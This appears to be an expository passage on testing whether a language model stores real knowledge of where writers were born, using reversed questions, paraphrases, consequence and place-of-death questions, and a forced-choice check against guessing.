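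The reversed questions are clearly harder. Compared with the originals, 22 answers became wrong and four became right. The p-value is 0.0005, or 0.002 after Holm's correction for four comparisons (the reversal and three paraphrases). Given the reversal curse, this result suggests that the model has trouble recalling some facts in the reversed direction, not that it has memorised only the wording.

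An entity association could produce the right town in every wording and work in reverse, but it should also produce "Vimmerby" when the question is where Lindgren died. The model makes this mistake for only six writers. It also names the right county or region for 69 writers, compared with 11 when the names are invented.

These totals fit an internal model better than any of the other explanations, but the passes on each test could come from different facts. The failures add up to 26 + 34 + 31 + 6 = 97, so as few as three facts might pass all four tests (the four wordings, the reversal, the consequence and the question about death). The tester therefore has to count the facts that pass every test. If 52 do, the language model probably has an internal model of about half the facts, with a margin of error of around ten points. It can recall many of the others in some ways but not all.

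Changing the last number in the table from 6 to 71 would reverse this verdict. The model would name the birthplace as the place of death for 71 writers, so at most 29 facts could pass every test. An entity association would also explain most of the other results. A link between Lindgren and Vimmerby would produce the correct answers in all four wordings and in reverse, and a link between Vimmerby and Kalmar County would produce the correct answer about the consequence. Only the low score on the nonsense prompts would seem to conflict with this explanation, and the model's tendency to reject nonsense could account for that score.

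The tester would still have to rule out guessing. A model that knows where a writer was born but not where she died might guess her birthplace when asked where she died. To check this, the tester can ask "Was Astrid Lindgren born in Vimmerby, or did she die there?" For half of the writers, the question should name the town where they died, so that the model can't score well by always choosing "born". If the model gets about 50 of the 100 right, it has probably linked each writer's name to the town's without storing how they are related. If it gets 95 right, it knows which towns are birthplaces, and its wrong answers about deaths were probably guesses.
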